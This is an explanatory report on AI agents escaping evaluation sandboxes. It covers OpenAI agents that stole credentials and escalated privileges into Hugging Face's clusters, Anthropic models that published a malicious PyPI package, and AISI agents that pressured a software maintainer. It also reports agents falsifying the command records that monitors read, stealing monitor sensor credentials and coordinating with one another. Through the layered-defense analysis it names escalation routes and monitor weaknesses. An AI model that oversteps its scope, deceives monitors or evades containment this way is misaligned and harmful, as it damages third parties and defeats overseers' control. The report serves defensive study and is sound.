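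One of OpenAI's own limits, its outbound network controls, worked for a while. On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. The controls blocked the connection even though the agent controlled the machine. The agent then went through the package service, which the controls had to let it reach.

### What one worker at Hugging Face could open

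The agents got their first Hugging Face credentials on July 10, when one of them found 14 users' tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, confirmed that the tokens gave write access, and posted them to the message board. The agents had also taken over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left accessible without a login. That gave them a base outside OpenAI's network.

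Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that people upload. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls this pipeline the point where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". On Saturday, July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a worker, one of the pipeline's processing programs, to disclose its settings. These included production credentials, which were on the message board 26 minutes later. At 16:07 UTC, an agent ran its first command on a worker.

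A program that opens strangers' files will probably run hostile code sooner or later, so its identity's permissions matter most. An agent on one worker used token requests and access to the node's kubelet to get into a privileged pod, and from there it took full control of the node. Shortly before midnight, the main group of agents used a worker's service-account token to read a secret belonging to Hugging Face's access management tool for Kubernetes, which connects to many clusters. With that secret, an agent could list about 54 destinations and view the whole inventory of one cluster as an administrator would, but could not change anything.

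Early on July 12, agents created a privileged pod with access to the node's files in one connected cluster, and another pod in a second cluster. This was less than 13 hours after the first command on a single worker.

Most of the agents' spread depended on one permission, which let a worker that reads datasets also read the secret of a tool that manages access to clusters. The worker had no obvious need for that secret. Without the permission, the agents would still have controlled a node and the credentials on it, but they would have needed a different way into the other clusters. They might have found one, since they also collected credentials for cloud accounts, code repositories and the company's messaging system.

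Under the same conditions, narrow permissions limited what an agent could do with credentials from another worker. A GPT-5.6 agent ran code on that worker and obtained temporary credentials for its node. Kubernetes accepted them and let the agent read the node and its pod, but refused requests for wider listings and for secrets.

In this intrusion, a program's service account opened a path to several clusters, while the credential of the node it ran on gave access to almost nothing, even though a node's credential sounds more powerful. Refusals of the node's credential stopped only the agent that received them, because other agents already held the service account's token and shared what they found. When agents pool their credentials, an analyst has to compute the effective privilege of the whole group, starting from every right that any member holds.

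Network limits at Hugging Face failed in a similar way. The company made its code repositories accessible only from its private network (VPN), but the key for joining that network was among the Kubernetes secrets the agents had read. The agents used the key to enroll the machine they controlled at Modal, then downloaded four private repositories. Tailscale, which makes the VPN software, says workload identity, network traffic logs and safer default settings could have reduced the risk. With workload identity, a copied key would not have been enough to join the network.

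In total, agents ran code on 41 workers. They also changed a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, which set off automatic tests, but nobody merged it. Hugging Face checked its published packages and container images and found no tampering.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the intrusion. The company disclosed the intrusion on Thursday, July 16, and wrote that it had detected it earlier that week. Most of the damage had therefore probably been done by the time the company detected it.

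Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, reports 17,613 logged actions between July 9 and July 13. The busiest day was Saturday, July 11, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Among its improvements, Hugging Face lists paging a responder within minutes for a serious alert on "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend alerts had been slower to reach someone.

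The intrusion had begun to wind down by then. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12 and couldn't determine why. The drop in activity after that date is therefore poor evidence that a defense at either company stopped the agents.

To contain the intrusion, Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected nodes, and revoked and replaced the credentials the agents had touched. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and tightened admission control on its clusters. To find out what the agents had done, it gave their action log to language models to analyze. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safety filters couldn't tell whether attack commands came from an investigator or an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would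 usually take days. It advises other companies to have an open-weight model ready to run on their own machines before an incident, which also keeps any credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

### The key that a different model found

At this point, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

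OpenAI's own systems were still exposed. On July 13, agents had used another previously unknown flaw in the package service to steal the key it uses to sign credentials. Anyone with this key could make an administrator credential that the service would accept. The agents left key material and code for forging credentials in part of the service's storage that anyone could read without logging in.

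On July 19, agents in a separate run found the key there. They ran on a different unreleased model, which had the same origins as OpenAI's next model, Astra, but different later training. They forged a new credential and regained administrator access. Deleting the earlier agents' accounts would not have prevented this, because anyone with the key could create another administrator. OpenAI would have had to replace the key, but it hadn't yet discovered the theft.

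That day's alarm was about unusual identity-related requests from roles belonging to the package service. The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's report.

| Time on July 19 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alarm |
| 14:43 | Agents steal tokens and read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors |
| 15:59 | Agents escape a container and take full control of its node |
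| 16:35 | Agents create privileged pods, the second of which can read a copy of a node's disk |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the package service |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

The first step of the halt came five hours and 34 minutes after the alarm. Under the timing condition, the alarm left enough time to prevent everything else in the table, but the decision came too late to stop any of it. The stolen sensor credentials are especially worrying because an agent with enough time might have used them against the monitoring.

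The agents also relied on familiar weaknesses. They escaped the container through a publicly known flaw that OpenAI hadn't yet patched on that machine. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a talk in which OpenAI added that the agents had obtained credentials from the cloud metadata service and exploited service accounts with too many permissions. They gained administrator rights over the cluster.

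After the runs were stopped, responders spent the first hours of July 20 removing what remained. They terminated six pods that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from starting anywhere, cut off outbound network access for its research containers, and later removed the package service from that environment. It also rebuilt the cluster. By July 23, it had shut down the known workloads that used models from the research model's family. On July 29, staff found one more version of the model still running and shut it down.

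OpenAI learned of its connection to the Hugging Face intrusion during this clean-up. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face on July 20 to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had used them.

### What OpenAI changed

The network changes address the package service most directly. OpenAI is restricting outbound connections from its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, even through another service, except to use a cached copy of web content when a task needs it. They must run in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster, so that if one set fails, the other should still work. Another control is meant to prevent workloads from changing their own network limits, which matters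 because the agents created publicly reachable load balancers on July 19.

OpenAI is also adding decoys, sensors on its machines, and automatic probes of its controls. It is developing a tool that would stop every evaluation of a given type across the company, or every run of a given agent. The tool would have helped in July, when finding the last copy of one model took until the 29th.

The 30-minute rule is probably the most important change to the response. When the most severe alerts page the safety, security and research staff, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On June 27, the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. Under the new rule, responders who had confirmed that the alert was genuine would have had no grounds to let the run continue.

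The rule applies only after a person or system classes an alert as severe, and an alert about a port sweep during a hacking test might not qualify. OpenAI aims to send a notification within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, so a pause could come an hour after the first sign. That would have been soon enough on July 11 and July 19, but it depends on somebody answering. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't respond.

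The alerts come mostly from monitors that read a model's written reasoning along with its actions. OpenAI had such monitors before the incident but wasn't running them on these evaluations. It now requires them for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

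This estimate comes from OpenAI, the company under scrutiny, and METR did not set out to check it. OpenAI also had the incident's transcripts when it improved the monitors' ability to detect this sort of behavior, so the monitors may do less well against something new. The estimate does fit what the agents wrote, since many of them described their plans plainly. But it only covers whether the monitors would page staff, not whether the agents would be halted. A genuine warning to OpenAI's staff on June 27 did not prevent the breach two weeks later.

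The agents also tried to falsify the records that monitors read. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small misrepresentations of the agent's commands. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Even so, it is safer for a monitor to take its record of actions from the system that executes them.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

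### Ordinary failures or a new kind of attacker?

Security specialists disagree about what the incident mainly demonstrates. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it an operational failure rather than evidence of what AI can do. He argues that OpenAI put agents trained to exploit software into an environment that wasn't designed for hostile code and gave them all access to one networked service. Engineers have known about this kind of mistake for more than 30 years, and they build modern sandboxes on the assumption that something will eventually break out. Elastic similarly calls the path through Hugging Face "familiar" and says its rules already watch for such behavior. Elastic sells those rules, and detecting a step in an attack doesn't guarantee a response in time.

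Several facts support this reading. Agents used valid tokens that people had left in public. OpenAI had a machine with a known flaw, and both companies had service accounts with more rights than they needed. People at OpenAI saw warnings in May and June but let the work continue. The outbound controls blocked an agent that had taken over its virtual machine, so limits that OpenAI applied strictly could hold even against these models. Hugging Face was also unusually easy to attack in one respect, because it has a very large number of interfaces that run untrusted models and code (Martin Alderson, quoted in Willison, 2026).

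Others see a change in what attackers can do. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes this as the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of agents designing and carrying out such an attack. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* quotes Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, calling it "an unprecedented event". OpenAI argues that defenders can no longer assume that a sophisticated intrusion needs continuous human direction or is limited by how much a few people can attend to. OpenAI has some incentive to favor this explanation because its own isolation failed, but Hugging Face, the victim, reached much the same view before it knew who was responsible.

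The previously unknown flaws and the agents' cooperation bear most on this reading. Within a few weeks, agents found several such flaws in the package service and more in Hugging Face's software. They divided the work, passed credentials to one another and built on discoveries from separate runs, with no person directing them. The 13 hours at Hugging Face are weaker evidence than they may appear, because an attacker with AI assistance had gained administrator rights in another company's cloud in 8 minutes the previous November.

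Ordinary failures explain fairly well how far the agents got. With a narrower service account at Hugging Face, or an isolated package service for each run at OpenAI, the same models would have had a much harder time. The July clean-up held for only 47 hours for a different reason. OpenAI's responders found the flaw, closed it and reported it to the vendor, as a competent team would have done after an intrusion by people, but they then restarted the tests with agents that could find the next flaw in the same service.

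## How well permissions and tripwires hold against capable agents

The July intrusion shows that permissions and tripwires can fail against capable agents, but one case can't show how often. Controlled tests, test networks and other real incidents each provide some evidence of the failure rate.

A controlled test runs the same agents with and without a security measure, so any large difference in the results probably comes from the measure. The decoy experiments and the Progent tests worked this way. Such tests quantify a measure's effect, but only against the attacks that the researchers included. A test with weaker agents also won't reveal whether a more capable agent could break the software that enforces the measure.

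A cyber range is a simulated company network that an agent has to cross one system at a time. Researchers use it to test whether a model can carry out a long intrusion without help. They seldom learn which permission or alarm would have stopped the model, because they usually keep the network fixed and change the model.

Real incidents involve the permissions and staff of working systems, but they have no comparison group, and the public hears only about the ones somebody noticed. This makes tripwires look more effective than they are, because undetected intrusions aren't counted. It also makes permissions look less effective, because nobody publishes the log entries when Kubernetes denies an agent's requests and the agent gives up.

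### Crossing test networks

Many of the recent results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then tested a newer version of the model, which also completed Cooling Tower, a network that no model had completed before. On December 1, it published results for Zero Energy, its hardest network so far.

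| Network | Model | Tested or published | Attempts that solved it | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | 6 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None | Stronger security controls |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Every completed run | Stronger security controls |
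| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Every completed run | Stronger security controls |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model that solves a network in 6 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate of about 26% to 88% (95% confidence interval), so the difference between the two models on The Last Ones may be due to chance.

The spring results also don't show how well tripwires work. According to AISI, its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The agents started with access to the network, and experts had arranged its weaknesses into a chain that led to the goal.

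Zero Energy is a better test of permissions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network whose designers had not deliberately planted a route, so the models had to find their own. A team that has removed every escalation path it could find from its own cluster is in much the same position. The controls held in every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July intrusion, but failed in every completed run by either Astra model. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so customers using the public versions wouldn't see the same results. The findings are also better evidence about prevention than about detection, because they come from a test of strong controls rather than of a team that answers alarms.

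A separate AISI project comes closer to the problem of effective privilege. AISI reports that a model found a five-step path by which an ordinary user of a shared computing system could reach other users' workloads and data. AISI's engineers could follow the path but found it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The search cost less than £150 in model fees, and the whole project cost under £1,000. A company can defend itself by running the same kind of search on its own cluster before it deploys an agent.

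Intruders can do much of this without access to the leading companies' models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three newer networks with stronger security than the early ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was released about four months after Mythos 5. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so a company can't count on a provider's filters to restrain an intruder's agent, even if those filters restrain the company's own agents.

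### One network setting at Anthropic

Anthropic's incidents show the risk of relying mainly on a single network setting to limit an agent. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional machine and recover a secret. Irregular, an outside company, had set up the environment. According to Virtualization Review (2026), the instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the environment connected.

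Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fortune (2026) reports that the package was available for about an hour and that 15 real systems installed it, including a security company's malware scanner. The model then used that company's credentials. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application.

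Anthropic took months to detect some of the incidents. It found three on July 24, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and the earliest of these dated from April. In August it found a fourth, from January. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. It then searched a broader set of 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. Fortune reports that none of the organizations affected by the first three incidents had detected them before Anthropic contacted them.

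The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so with an alarm, even a team that took an hour to respond could have stopped most of them early. But Anthropic mostly reviewed samples of its evaluation transcripts afterwards, and it concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment.

Anthropic later checked which of its current monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior. The classifiers in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic was testing its own monitors on incidents it already knew about, so the successes are weaker evidence than the failure.

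Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, to verify this before every evaluation, and to keep the model's access keys outside the environment. It also wants prompts to give an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment ("You do not have internet access"), since a description can turn out to be false. A cluster team can likewise verify its isolation by having the repair agent's pod attempt a forbidden connection at startup. If the connection succeeds, the agent shouldn't receive its task.

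In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less severe cases, some of them on US government websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real site, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, another example of an intermediary undoing a limit. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, a blunt measure that doesn't depend on predicting the next workaround.

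### When the agent is allowed online

AISI also had an incident in July, though it had given its agents internet access deliberately. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer.

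The activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Detection had taken up to three days because nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation as it ran.

The maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. The sandbox around AISI's internal systems held, but no agent tried to break out, so this is only weak evidence of its strength. The agents had permission to use the internet and used it for something nobody had intended. AISI now plans finer network controls for these exercises and wants staff to justify internet access each time they grant it.

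### The Sygnia case

Intruders who use AI agents test the same controls at ordinary companies. Muncaster describes a 72-hour AWS intrusion investigated by the security company Sygnia. It began when a lone attacker obtained an access key through a weakness in an internet-facing application. The attacker then used AI to help with four tasks at once: searching for more credentials, creating ways to return, copying databases, and disrupting services to pressure the victim.

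Sygnia found no new malware or previously unknown flaws. The attacker used plain-text secrets in storage buckets, along with gaps in identity management, deployment processes and cloud permissions. The victim also had weak monitoring and little preparation for an incident.

The measures in this field address several of those steps. Sygnia recommends accepting management requests only from trusted networks, which would have made the stolen key much less useful elsewhere. A permission ceiling that bars applications from creating users and keys would have removed an easy way for the attacker to return. Sygnia also recommends limiting outbound connections, which would have made it harder to copy the data out. We can't know how much these changes would have helped, since an attacker who is refused once can try something else.

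Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an even faster case. An attacker's agents took less than 10 hours to do what would normally take several teams of human testers about two weeks. The agents mapped the victim's systems, searched its code repositories, seized administrator credentials, and obtained master keys to its cloud AI infrastructure. Here too, the attacker relied on known techniques. Sygnia and Palo Alto Networks both sell help with such incidents, so they may have an incentive to exaggerate the threat, but their accounts of how the intruders got in don't make the AI look especially capable.

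### The arithmetic of layers

Companies usually respond to cases like these by adding layers of defense. Suppose the repair agent has to get past its cluster permissions, a network limit and a permission ceiling in AWS before it can reach customer data. If each layer fails in 1% of attempts and the failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail in the same attempt is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

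or one in a million.

But suppose the layers share a weakness, such as one administrator's credential that can change all of them, and the agent finds it in 0.1% of attempts. The chance of a breach is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared weakness. A fourth layer that the same credential can change would make almost no difference, whereas removing the credential would cut the risk about a thousandfold.

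Layers that look separate often depend on the same thing. Pods on a node share its kernel, and at OpenAI one package service connected agents both to the internet and to each other. The dependence is less obvious with the monitor that was persuaded by Mythos 5's reasoning. If a monitor relies on the agent's account of its actions, one false belief can make both the agent's caution and the monitor fail.

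### Retries and many agents

Even a small chance of failure adds up over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this to the two cases.

| Number of attempts | Independent layers only | With the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
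| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1% | More than 99.9% |

Attempts to act out of scope can come from one persistent agent or from many agents running at once. In AISI's July tests, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) included an out-of-scope action. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten runs includes such an action is about 90%.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. One of AISI's agents left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. When agents share discoveries, the first success makes the next ones much more likely. Attempts that rely on the same software flaw also succeed or fail together. If there is a 0.1% chance that a flaw exists, and every capable agent would find it, a thousand attempts are no more likely to cause a breach than one, but all thousand succeed if the flaw is there.

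The one-in-a-million figure also holds only if an agent starts again from outside after every failure. An agent that keeps each foothold needs only three successes, one for each layer. With a 1% chance per attempt, it has about an 8% chance of getting through all three layers within 100 attempts, compared with 0.01% if it starts over each time. This is a good reason to give the repair agent a fresh environment and new credentials for every task.

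Tripwires help by limiting the number of attempts. Let *h* be the chance that a failed attempt sets off an alarm that halts the agent immediately. The chance that the agent succeeds before it is halted is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*)

Suppose each attempt by an agent has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of triggering an alarm that stops the agent. The agent's chance of succeeding before it is stopped is then about 0.5%, however many times it tries. If each attempt has only a 1% chance of triggering the alarm, the agent's chance of success rises to about 9%. So an alarm that misses most attempts can still be very useful against an agent that has to try many times, but not against one that succeeds at its first attempt.

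How many agents an alarm halts matters as much as the alarm itself. If a thousand agents are trying, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99% when each alarm halts only the agent that triggered it, but about 0.5% when the first alarm halts them all.

### Are the fundamentals enough?

Some specialists think ordinary security measures are sufficient if companies apply them well. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for Sophos, argues that the fundamentals of the past three decades still determine the outcome. There is a lot of evidence for this view. During the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems in security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that in most cases they used basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

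The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country's organizations on cyber defense, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and November. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying, however, that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency is concerned that AI leaves less margin for error to organizations that neglect the basics. Zero Energy also gives this side some support, because stronger controls stopped GPT-5.6 Sol in every attempt.

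The opposing view is that a company can't trust any single control against agents that can find new flaws. The agents in the July intrusion found several in OpenAI's package service, and within months two newer models were getting through Zero Energy by routes that AISI hadn't planted. In response, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the agency urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments. On this view, a team should design each limit as if another had already failed, so that customer data stays out of the repair agent's reach even if the agent takes over its node.

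People who favor the fundamentals can answer that layered limits have always been one of them, and that an unknown flaw does the most damage when the system also contains known mistakes, such as the shared package service and the overly broad service account in July.

AI also helps to repair software. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a patch protects only the machines that have installed it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarizes the NCSC's advice after Zero Energy as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. For a cluster, that may mean replacing every node on the day a patch appears, which few teams can do without some disruption.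 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

The two sides therefore recommend many of the same measures and differ mainly on how much to spend guarding against undiscovered flaws. For a company whose storage buckets still contain plain-text passwords, the fundamentals clearly come first. A laboratory that trains models to exploit software has less reason to assume that any one service will withstand attack, because its own agents may be the first to find a flaw in it.

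### The case for better-behaved models

Anthropic argues that secure infrastructure is only one of several necessary layers, and that a model should behave appropriately when the others fail. Its main evidence is that behavior varies between models and responds to training. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue its attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it.

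Anthropic also trained a model on 80 exercises where cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, more than any of Anthropic's publicly available models did. The experiment suggests that flawed training can produce the behavior that permissions and tripwires have to contain, although Anthropic doesn't consider cheating during training the only cause.

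A rate of 30% is far too high for a team to depend on. The internal research model that broke into a company's application stopped once it concluded that the system was real, but when the researchers reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued. AISI concludes from its own incident that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. Anthropic also wants isolated environments but asks for better behavior as well, so the two positions are closer than they may seem.

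Unlike access limits, better behavior still helps after an agent has legitimately received access, and it reduces attempts on every other layer. If a new version of the repair agent tries to overstep one-tenth as often, *n* in the retry formula falls by 90%. However, every copy of a model has the same training, so all of a company's agents share any bad tendency, and a model update can introduce one everywhere on the same day. Better training also doesn't help against an intruder's agent, whose owner wants it to overstep.

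### Where the measures work best and worst

Permissions are most reliable against an agent's mistakes. Kubernetes rejects a forbidden request however capable the model is, and a confused agent usually isn't looking for a flaw in Kubernetes.

Permissions and tripwires work nearly as well against agents hijacked by planted text, as long as the text can act only through the agent's own rights. A narrow task scope, such as the ones Noyan's classifier predicted, leaves few rights to misuse. The protection weakens if the hijacked agent is good at finding flaws, because the planted text can make it look for flaws in its own limits.

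Strict limits can also stop models less capable than the newest ones, but not for long. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. If that gap holds, open-weight models could match the Astra models' performance on Zero Energy during 2027. A team that tests its cluster against this year's models should therefore test it again when stronger models appear.

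Unknown flaws in the enforcing software are a serious weakness because they can make even a correct policy ineffective. The team can't list these flaws, but it can limit what each one would expose, for instance by running the repair agent on its own nodes.

Shared services have a similar effect even when they have no unusual flaw. Giving each group of agents its own copy of a service adds expense and maintenance work, so it makes sense to start with services that can reach the internet or hold powerful credentials.

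Permissions and decoys protect least against harm an agent can do within the rights it has been granted. AISI's agents didn't need to break a network limit to contact the maintainer, and a person stopped the malicious code by reading it and refusing it. The repair agent could likewise deploy a faulty image that its role allows, so the team also needs tests and a gradual rollout.
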